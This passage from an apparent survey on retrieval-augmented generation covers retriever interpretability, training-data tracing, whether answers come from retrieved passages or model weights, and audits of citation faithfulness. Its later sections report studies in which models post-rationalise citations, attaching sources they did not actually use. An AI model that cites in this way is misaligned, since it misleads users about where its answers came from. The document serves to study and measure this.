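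Park and colleagues gave people a question, two passages and these descriptions, and asked which passage the retriever had ranked higher. People were right at least 90% of the time. They might have guessed many rankings from the passages alone, so the most telling cases are those where the retriever had ranked an unmarked passage above the one that annotators had marked as correct. Choosing the better passage would usually give the wrong answer in those cases, but people were still right 92% of the time.

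However, the readable version loses some information, and keeping more of it makes the explanation harder to interpret. When Park and colleagues searched with vectors rebuilt from 32 items, a score that is higher when the right passage ranks near the top fell from 0.411 to 0.328. With 128 items it recovered to 0.371, but the items became harder to tell apart. A language model could pick out a passage that didn't belong with an item 86% of the time with 32 items and 76% with 128.

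In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) went further and tested whether such concepts affect the score. They found the concepts that a question and a passage shared, removed those concepts' directions from the passage's vector, and recomputed the score. The score fell on all seven datasets, and it fell more than when they used concepts from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This is evidence that groups of shared concepts affect the score, but it doesn't show the effect of any single concept.

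Xetrieval's descriptions are also more specific. For a question about Marx's theory of profit, the ordinary method explained the match with labels such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", while Xetrieval offered "Surplus value and capitalist profit". But Xetrieval adds networks that predict vectors for a summary of the passage, a statement of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers about it. The concept of surplus value was active only in these predicted vectors, not in the passage's own vector, so the label may describe what the passage implies more than what the retriever's vector plainly contains.

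*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar method. These tools need a separately trained network and approximate labels, so a dense retriever is still harder to inspect than a keyword search.

### Tracing a closed-book answer to its training text

The part of RAG's answer that came from BART's weights also derives from text BART was trained on. Similarly, every answer from a closed-book model derives from that model's training text. Two kinds of tool are designed to find the training text behind an answer.

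*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds wording in a model's response that also appears in its training data. It was built for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose public training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The program indexes every position in this text, sorted by the words that follow. For each point in the response, one search finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the training data. The program keeps the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response of 458 tokens.

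If the model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can use OLMoTrace to find web pages in the training data with the same words. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat these pages as the cause of the response or as evidence for it. OLMoTrace searches only after the model has finished writing, whereas RAG gives the passages it retrieves to the generator as input, so those passages could have affected the answer.

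Looking for identical wording also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on computer code with renamed variables and functions. Every new name broke up a run of matching text. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but its ranking score was 30 to 45 points lower on those longer than 15.

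Influence functions try to estimate cause directly. They ask how the model's error on an answer would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model without each example in turn would be impossibly expensive, so the method uses an approximation:

*I*(*z*, *z′*) = ∇*L*(*z′*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *z′* is the answer under study. The gradient ∇*L* shows how the error responds to a small change in each weight. If two gradients point the same way, a training step that helps with *z* also helps with *z′*. The matrix *H* corrects for how sharply the error curves in each direction.

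In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied a gradient-based tracing method called TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters. They reduced each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which let them compare an answer with all 365 million training examples, much as dense retrieval compares vectors. To check the results, they trained the finished model for one more step on an example and measured how much the probability of the answer rose.

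The examples that TrackStar found raised the answer's probability more than those from keyword search, but keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact. Many of the influential examples only gave the model more training on certain names or kinds of answer. So in a closed-book model too, the text that supports an answer can differ from the text that caused the model to give it, although Chang and colleagues found that the gap narrowed with larger models and more training.

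Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a stricter test with small models. They trained a model on Wikipedia, picked out facts it had learned, and removed the sentences that name both parts of such a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that name only one part, if that part is not too common. A second model, trained on the remaining text, scored 17.3% on the facts with enough coverage in Wikipedia, compared with 20.5% for the first. The second model also got some facts right that the first had missed, so this is a net difference. The first model got only 261 facts right that the second missed.

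For those facts, Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten training sentences that one influence method ranked highest. Only 19% named both parts of the fact, and 66% named just one. Some of the sentences that named one part may have contributed to the model's answer, because frequent mentions of Paris, for example, make it a more likely answer in general. Others looked like by-products of the method, which gives extra weight to very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

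The estimates may also be inaccurate. The formula assumes that training has brought the error to a true minimum, which rarely happens with neural networks, and the effect of leaving out one example can vary from one training run to the next. Testing an estimate properly requires training another model, which is practical only for small models. With REALM or RAG, an inspector can test whether a retrieved passage mattered by removing it and running the same model again.

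## Does the answer come from the passages or from the weights?

RAG sometimes gives the right answer when none of its retrieved passages contains it. Lewis and colleagues report that it answered 11.8% of such questions correctly on Natural Questions. An extractive reader would have scored zero on them because it can only copy answers from the passages. They count this as an advantage of generating answers over extracting them.

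RAG can give an answer that none of its retrieved passages contain. This ability is also a weakness for anyone trying to trace the answer, because the only sources RAG can list are those passages.

### Right answers that no passage contained

The 11.8% figure doesn't show how RAG reached these answers. BART may have inferred some of them, for example by working out a person's year of death from their year of birth and age at death. Sometimes a passage may have given only a hint. For example, a mention of Buckingham Palace might lead BART to produce a fact about Britain from its weights. BART could also have recalled an answer outright, regardless of what the retriever returned.

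Recall alone could account for the whole figure. Two of RAG's creators and a colleague, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from Natural Questions against the training set. They found that 32.5% were rewordings of a training question, often differing by only a word or two. The test set asks "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", for instance, and the training set asks "who does max voice in a goofy movie". They then split the exact-match scores by this overlap:

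| System | All questions | Question repeated from training | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR with its extractive reader | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| BART with no passages | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART, fine-tuned on the same questions as RAG but given no passages, answered 26.5% of the test questions correctly, more than twice RAG's 11.8% on questions where the retriever failed to find the answer. Nearly all of BART's score came from memorizing the fine-tuning questions, since a program that finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer did just as well. The comparison doesn't prove that RAG's 11.8% came from its weights, because those questions are probably harder than average.

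In the same table, RAG beat BART, which had no passages, by only 3 points on repeated questions but by 24 points on questions whose answers were new. Repeated questions made up 32.5% of the test and RAG answered 70.7% of them correctly, so they supplied about 23 of its 44.5 points. The passages may therefore have made little difference to roughly half of RAG's correct answers.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, also tested RAG on questions where retrieval failed. They gave it five passages per question, and for 37% of the development questions none contained the answer. In those cases RAG wrote something found in no passage 42.1% of the time, and 11.2% of these answers were right. RAG therefore gave a correct answer that was in no passage for about 4.7% of the questions where retrieval failed, well below 11.8%, though on different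 questions and possibly with fewer passages. They also found that RAG's answers in these cases differed from those of a closed-book T5 model 88.3% of the time, and took this as a sign that the passages still had some influence. This is weak evidence, since T5 and BART would often disagree even without passages.

A few answers may be lucky guesses. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compiled 600 questions about news articles from 2025, all published after the training data of their three small models ended. With no passages, the models still got between 7% and 16% right. Some questions leave few plausible answers, such as one about which part of the body a singer had fractured. (A language model did the marking, which is more lenient than exact match.)

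Larger models do this far more often. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if a plausible answer follows from them. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by this rule, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. When the passages were insufficient, leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Some correct answers remained even after Joren and colleagues removed the questions that a model could answer with no passages. Those answers seem to have needed both the passages and the weights.

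### Changing the answer in the passage

When a passage and the weights lead to the same answer, the answer doesn't show which one produced it. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) made the two conflict by changing a fact in the passage and asking the question again, a method called counterfactual substitution.

The researchers started from questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, each with a passage that contained the answer. A program replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a different answer of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset. For example, a passage on the First World War now said that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model that follows this passage should answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the US fought in that war, but the model in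 the example answered "Germany".

Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They sorted its new answers into the original one, the substitute, and anything else. If *p*_o is the share of original answers and *p*_s the share of substitutes, the memorisation ratio is

*M*_R = *p*_o / (*p*_o + *p*_s)

If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and another answer the rest of the time, its ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

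The main model was a T5 reader, fine-tuned on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in that set, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. When the model answered from memory instead of the passage, it therefore seems to have relied mostly on what it learned in fine-tuning, as BART did when it recalled answers to repeated questions.

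Larger models kept the original answer more often. As models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio on familiar questions rose from below 15% to at least 50%, with no sign of levelling off. For the largest models it rose on unfamiliar questions too.

Poor retrieval during training had a similar effect. Longpre and colleagues trained some readers on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often, and these readers had higher ratios. This is probably because a reader can't learn to find an answer in a passage that lacks it, so it can reduce its training error only by storing the answer in its weights. REALM's builders worried about the same thing when they gave their retriever a warm start.

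The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these answers from the T5 reader and found that 47.5% appeared nowhere in the passage. When a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the reader translated the name as "the oiled bird". The ratio can therefore be low even when many answers don't come from the passage.

This matters particularly for extractive readers, which copy their answers from the passage. When Longpre and colleagues repeated the test with one, memorisation became negligible because the original answer was no longer there to copy. But at least 15% of answers changed to something other than the substitute, and 27% did on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles that the reader had not trained on. An inspector could still trace each of these answers to an exact location in the passage. In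 a sample of 40, about two thirds were unrelated words from the passage, and the rest partly matched the original answer or the substitute.

Some of this instability has causes other than a conflict with memory. In a separate test, Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The T5 reader still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time, although strict scoring explains part of that. The substitutions were also imperfect, as human graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

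Longpre and colleagues proposed adding altered passages to the training data, with the substitute marked as the right answer. This trained the reader to answer from the passage rather than from memory. The ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on training questions and from 27.1% to 1.9% on familiar new questions. Accuracy with unaltered passages fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, where memory had been useful, but rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on new questions with new answers. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) still uses this approach, offering 99,094 questions with substituted answers for training models.

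### Readers that take several passages

Longpre and colleagues gave their reader a single passage, but RAG and most later systems use several. Chen, Zhang and Choi repeated the test with RAG and with Fusion-in-Decoder, whose decoder can draw on all the passages at once. They altered every passage that mentioned the answer. The fifth column below is 100 minus their figures for the original and substitute answers.

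| Reader | Passages | Original answer (%) | Substitute (%) | Something else (%) | Memorisation ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 5 | 11.6 | 63.7 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 1 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 44.2 | 4.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 100 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |

When each model read five passages, Fusion-in-Decoder's ratio was less than a third of RAG's. Chen, Zhang and Choi suggest that reading passages together, instead of marginalising over them, discourages memorisation. Better retrieval may also explain some of the difference, since the five passages included the answer for 72.9% of questions with Fusion-in-Decoder and 62.5% with RAG. Across their experiments, the ratio fell as retrieval during training improved, which agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding.

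But with five passages, Fusion-in-Decoder gave the substitute less often than RAG did and a third answer much more often, so the table doesn't show that it followed the passages more faithfully. Exact match may overstate the number of third answers by rejecting answers with slightly different wording, but the low ratio on its own makes the system look more dependable than it was.

Chen, Zhang and Choi also altered only some of the passages, so that the passages contradicted one another. The reader models then tended to choose the answer that matched their weights, although they seldom gave that answer when all the passages contradicted it.

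The reader can also copy an answer from a passage that doesn't support it. One question asked when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, and the passage said that the 1995 team had won it. The researchers changed such passages to say, for example, that the 1995 team "did not win". The reader often still returned the same answer with high confidence.

### Random passages in place of the retrieved ones

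*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) gave a clear early warning, based on a system that had topped a public leaderboard. The system combined a retriever built from REALM's with a generator of 486 million parameters. Its task, ELI5, was to write paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as why almost all boats are white.

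As a control, they then replaced the retrieved passages at test time with random paragraphs from Wikipedia and changed nothing else. The answers' ROUGE-L score hardly changed, going from 24.42 with the retrieved passages to 24.20 with the random ones. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that an answer shares, in order, with a human-written one.

People could hardly tell the difference either. Shown both answers, they preferred the one written with retrieved passages 40% of the time and the one written with random passages 33% of the time, and called the rest a tie. With a setting that made the writing more varied, the preference reversed, to 31% for retrieved passages and 37% for random ones.

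The generator had learned to answer without relying on the retriever, even for questions where the retriever found the right article. The retriever was competitive with others on the leaderboard, so this was not retrieval collapse, in which the retriever returns the same passages for every question. Krishna and colleagues suggest that training did little to teach the generator to use the passages, because at least 81% of the 300 validation questions they checked also appeared in the training set in different words, and the human answers shared few words with the retrieved passages.

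The experiment also shows that word overlap is weak evidence that an answer came from a passage, because two texts on the same subject share vocabulary even when neither is the source of the other. Of the words in the system's answers, 52.3% also appeared in the retrieved passages. When the generator received random passages instead, 51.2% of the words in its answers still appeared in the retrieved passages, which it had never processed. For nouns and numbers that weren't in the question, the figures were 34.4% and 31.7%.

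RAG had trouble with this task too, scoring 14.1 on ROUGE-L compared with 20.6 for BART without retrieval. But that gap deserves little weight because ROUGE-L is easy to inflate. Repeating the question five times scored 16.9, which is higher than RAG's score.

### What happens inside the model

All of these experiments compare a model's outputs. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, looked inside one model, Atlas. They used only questions that Atlas could answer both with and without a passage, so either source would have been enough. They then put a false answer in the passage and measured

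*Y* = log [*P*(false answer | passage) / *P*(true answer | passage)]

A positive value means the model relies more on the passage than on its memory, and a negative value means the reverse. Atlas mostly copied the false answer.

Farahani and Johansson used a form of causal tracing to find out how Atlas uses the passage. In one experiment, they took states from a run with the false passage and inserted them into a run with the true one. Only the states at the words of the answer moved the output much towards the false answer. In another experiment, they added noise to the words in the passage that named the subject ("Sweden") or the relation ("capital"), then restored them. These words mattered mainly in the early layers. They conclude that Atlas first checks whether a passage is relevant and, if it is, copies the answer.

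Their examples show how crude the check can be. Asked for the capital of Sweden, Atlas responded to different passages as follows:

| Claim in the passage | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Milan became Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became Italy's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Milan has been the capital since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
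| Milan has been well known in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |

The last passage says nothing about capitals, yet it produced the most confident false answer. A mention of Sweden seems to have been enough.

The main experiments used short template sentences and a single model trained to use retrieved text, though a test on real passages gave similar results. Causal tracing also has limits, because in Hase and colleagues' experiments its results barely predicted where editing a fact would succeed. The roles of a model's components may not be stable either. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) cites work on attention heads, small components that move information between words. Some heads seemed to promote the passage and others memory, but they could switch roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly.

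### Models from 2025 and 2026

The early results suggested that bigger models would ignore their passages more and more. That is not what happened. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five much newer models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Before each question came one sentence that stated a wrong answer as fact. These are the percentages of cases in which each model adopted it:

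| Model | Right with no passage | Followed the false sentence | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

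(The first column is the share of correct answers. The last comes from a subset of 100 questions.)

This is partly because the models couldn't answer many of the questions to begin with, and so had no correct answer to override. But GPT-5.5 behaved the same way on questions it could answer. In one version of the test, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer before giving the false sentence. GPT-5.5 still adopted the falsehood for 98.2% of the questions it had previously got right, Claude for 93.2%, and Llama for only 56.6%.

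Memory had more influence when a model had already answered in an earlier turn of the conversation. Claude then followed the false sentence 95.3% of the time for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest visits, but 71.7% for those with the most. How often editors revised a subject's data made no difference. By contrast, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicts resistance to the text a model is given better than its popularity does. Both results may be right, since that work included facts that change over time or that people dispute, whereas a film's director rarely changes.

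Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence every time when they were told to use only the document. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly ignored the false sentence when they were told that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge. So whether such a model answers from the passage or from its weights depends heavily on a line in the prompt that the user of a finished product may never see.

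Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that it is harder to stop a model from using its memory than this suggests. They first recorded each model's answer without any passages, then gave it passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction might be that Mars's gravity made them, and the absurd one that a dance party did. The models had to explain their reasoning and choose among four answers.

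When GPT-5.2 was told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. This was the largest drop among the six models tested, which included open models with as few as 7 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 also failed to ignore the passage when told to rely only on its memory, scoring 89.2 when the passage agreed with that memory and 33.7 when it plausibly disagreed. Contradictions did little to lower any model's score when the task was only to copy out the sentence that answered the question.

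That last result may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat a name from a one-line statement, which is close to copying. Sun and colleagues' models had to draw a conclusion from a passage, which gives the weights more opportunity to affect the answer. The prompts also differed, since Jeripity Venkata's included a warning that the document might be wrong. Neither study used ordinary search engine output, and Jeripity Venkata cautions that results from invented conflicts don't reliably carry over to real documents.

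### Why the results changed

One explanation is that the early tests were unfair. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites work from 2024 that attributes models' apparent reliance on memory to crude word substitutions in the test passages. A passage in which the US fights Taiwan in 1917 still reads like a passage about Germany. A fluent, well-argued false passage, however, easily persuades leading models. Jeripity Venkata offers the same explanation but did not test it by comparing the two kinds of passage on the same questions.

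The coherence of the passages can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Zhang and Choi used the same kind of substitution as Longpre and colleagues, and Fusion-in-Decoder kept the original answer only 2.4% of the time when given 100 passages. Training on altered passages also nearly stopped T5 from keeping the original answer, though the test passages were no more coherent. Both results suggest that what a model has learned to do with the text it receives also matters. Models from 2025 and 2026 have been trained extensively to follow their prompts, which would also push them toward the answer in the passages, but none of these studies isolates that cause.

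Tang and colleagues tested another approach, which turns each retrieved passage into a small set of weight changes and adds them to the model while it answers. Models then more reliably followed passages that contradicted their memory. But the method lost much of the passages' detail when used without the text, and a person can't read the weight changes.

Current models have also memorised more of the questions that researchers use to test them. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) studies AI agents that search for evidence and pass it to a separate model, which writes the answer. On 3,869 test questions, a DeepSeek model got 36.65% exactly right with no evidence, and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B to write the answers because it could answer fewer questions from memory, so its correct answers would depend more on the evidence.

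For a model such as GPT-5.5, either the weights or the passage can be enough to produce an answer. GPT-5.5 answered 62% of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly with no passage, and a single false sentence changed nearly all of those answers. If it answers correctly when given a true passage, removing the passage would usually leave the answer unchanged, which suggests that the answer came from the weights. But altering the passage would usually change the answer, which suggests that it came from the passage.

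## Does a citation show which passage the model used?

Most systems called RAG today work differently from the 2020 model. Developers put the retrieved passages into the prompt of a general-purpose language model and ask it to write an answer with citations. The passages are usually numbered, and the model writes a marker such as "[2]" after a sentence. A user who asks about the UK's currency may get "The currency of the UK is the pound [2]", and will probably take the marker to mean the answer came from passage 2.

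### From a sum over passages to a written marker

The original RAG had a document posterior because its generator processed each passage separately. A prompted system joins all *k* passages into a single input, and the model gives the answer a single probability:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *z*_1, …, *z*_k) = Π_i *p*(*y*_i | *x*, *z*_1, …, *z*_k, *y*_1:i−1)

The model can now use one passage to interpret another, but the formula has no weighted sum over passages, so there is no document posterior to give each passage's share of the answer's probability. The citation marker is one of the tokens *y*_i, and the model generates it like any other token, from everything that comes before it, including the sentence it has just written. Training may make "[2]" likely after a sentence that resembles passage 2, but the calculation doesn't tie the marker to that passage's effect on the sentence.

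*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with one in which the model first drafts an answer and a separate program then matches its sentences to passages. The program may compare the wording or use a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. It can find good supporting text, but it has no information about how the model produced the sentences.

REALM and RAG searched once, using the question itself, but newer systems can use search agents, which are models that write their own queries, read the results and decide whether to search again. "Deep research" tools are agents that repeat this many times and then write a long report with citations, and several models often share the work. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe a common arrangement in which one model condenses web pages, a second writes notes from the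 condensed text, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. They compare the process to a "telephone game" because both the text and its citations can change at each step. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of these systems, the orchestrator works from the notes, so the model that writes the final citation may never have processed the page it cites.

### How often cited pages support the text

It is easier to check whether a cited page supports a sentence than whether the model used that page to write it, because the first check needs only the sentence and the page. In an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the answers of four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged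 from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. Liu told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that it was unclear how often the engines relied on what they had retrieved and how often they produced content from the model itself.

The largest recent audit covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split these into 98,020 individual claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. It classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. The pages did not address 7.0% of all claims, and for the rest of the unsupported claims, they contradicted the claim or disagreed with one another. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 verdicts. However, a claim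 counted as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, which is a more lenient test than checking the link beside the claim.

Results were much worse for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). A further fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

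Several differences probably contribute to the gap between the two audits. Agnoli and colleagues used longer and harder questions, whereas half of the trending searches were about sport. They also compared each statement with its own citations, using a different checker. That checker was stricter than people, and correcting for this raised their figure from 47.1% to 56.7%.

Audits of research agents vary even more. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Raising the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 cut the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues' program treated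 each citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so some of the failures may be claims that the citation was never meant to cover.

Hirsch and colleagues tested three highly ranked open-source systems and found that citations supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the sentences that needed them. In AI-Q, the best of the three, they traced 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator. On a larger set of questions, giving the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of notes raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7%.

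*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public search and research tools in August 2025. The share of relevant statements with no support in any listed source ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, and the checking was done by a language model whose judgments matched people's only moderately. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranges from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system reaches 65% for citation quality. These figures depend so much on the questions, the checker and what is counted that no single rate describes AI search tools in general.

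Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews with lists of points that physicians had written for each question. Overviews whose citations supported them well were no more accurate than the others (the correlation was 0.01), and those without citations scored about as well as those with them. This may be because Google's Gemini model answers mostly from its weights, or because it writes the answer first and then searches for pages that agree with it. The cited pages may also have been out of date or incomplete. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

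### What makes a citation faithful

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the cited passage was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Most audits test only whether the passage supports the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" to the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The first of two retrieved passages states that Berlin is the capital, and the second says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model took its answer from the first passage and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answered from its weights and then cited the first passage because it matches the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation. The model may also cite the nightlife passage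 because it contains the word "Berlin", in which case the citation is both post-rationalised and wrong.

A reader who opens the nightlife passage can see that it doesn't support the answer. But when the model cites the first passage, the reader sees the same text whether the answer came from that passage or from the model's weights, and an audit that checks whether cited passages support the answers counts both cases as successes.

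The causal condition is also hard to test, because removing a passage and altering it can identify different sources, as with GPT-5.5. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is abstract and propose two checks that any faithful citation should pass. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or reach it another way, such as from memory. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer doesn't change, the citation shouldn't change either.

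They used the second check on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. It answered questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added the phrase to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone adds no new information, so they took a citation to the altered passage as a sign that the model was matching words.

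When the altered passage was a random one, the model cited it for the phrase in 12% of cases. The rate was 55% for passages the model had already cited for something else, and 57% for passages it had judged relevant but not cited.

This last result appears in the paper's summary as "up to 57% of the citations" lacking faithfulness, which is easy to misread. The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited in one of three versions of the test, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It counts only the cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time across the three versions.

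The test has other limits. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so a new citation to the altered passage may not have replaced the original one. Cohere's prompt makes the model choose which passages to cite, write the answer without citations, and then write it again with them. The results may partly reflect this procedure, and a model that writes its answer and citations together might behave differently. Wallat and colleagues describe their evidence as limited and call for tests on more models and datasets.

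### Four words about the Joker

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller open models and added a control. They also asked whether training a search agent to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful.

In one example, Khan and Bhuyan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered that Heath Ledger does and cited a passage about Ledger that says so. Another passage summarised the plot of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of this summary and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

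In each test, a program chose the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence in the first answer and added them to a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited. After the second run, the program found the sentence that best matched the original and checked whether it now cited the altered passage. The prompt required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original one.

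A count of such citations doesn't show by itself that the added words caused them, because the model might have cited the passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without the added words:

Attributable rate = *P*(cites the passage | words added) − *P*(cites the passage | words not added)

The importance of this control depends on where the words go. These are the results for Qwen on Natural Questions, in percent:

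| Passage that receives the words | With the words | Without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited for this sentence | 14.0 | 0 | +14.0 |
| Taken from a different question | 10.8 | 0 | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence (citations counted anywhere in the answer) | 84.1 | 100 | −15.9 |

In the first row, the control rate has to be zero because removing the four words restores the original prompt. The program always picked the most probable token, so the model gives its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. In the second row, the experimenter also swaps in a new passage, which could itself attract citations. Khan and Bhuyan therefore had to measure how often this happened, and found only 17 cases out of 7,625 across all their models and datasets.

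The last row shows why the count needs a control. The 84.1% citation rate can't by itself show unfaithful citing, because the original answer had already cited all of these passages for other sentences. Adding the words made the model less likely to cite the passage anywhere in the answer. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the added words raised the rate by 13.0 points.

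The main test used the kind of passage in the first row. Khan and Bhuyan ran it on four datasets, three based on Wikipedia and one, RAGTruth, on other web text. They compared Qwen with three search agents that other teams had built by training the same model further with reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts at a task more likely. The reward came from checking the final answer against a known one, and one agent, R-Search, also earned rewards for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on citations. The attributable rates, in percent, were:

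| Dataset | Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

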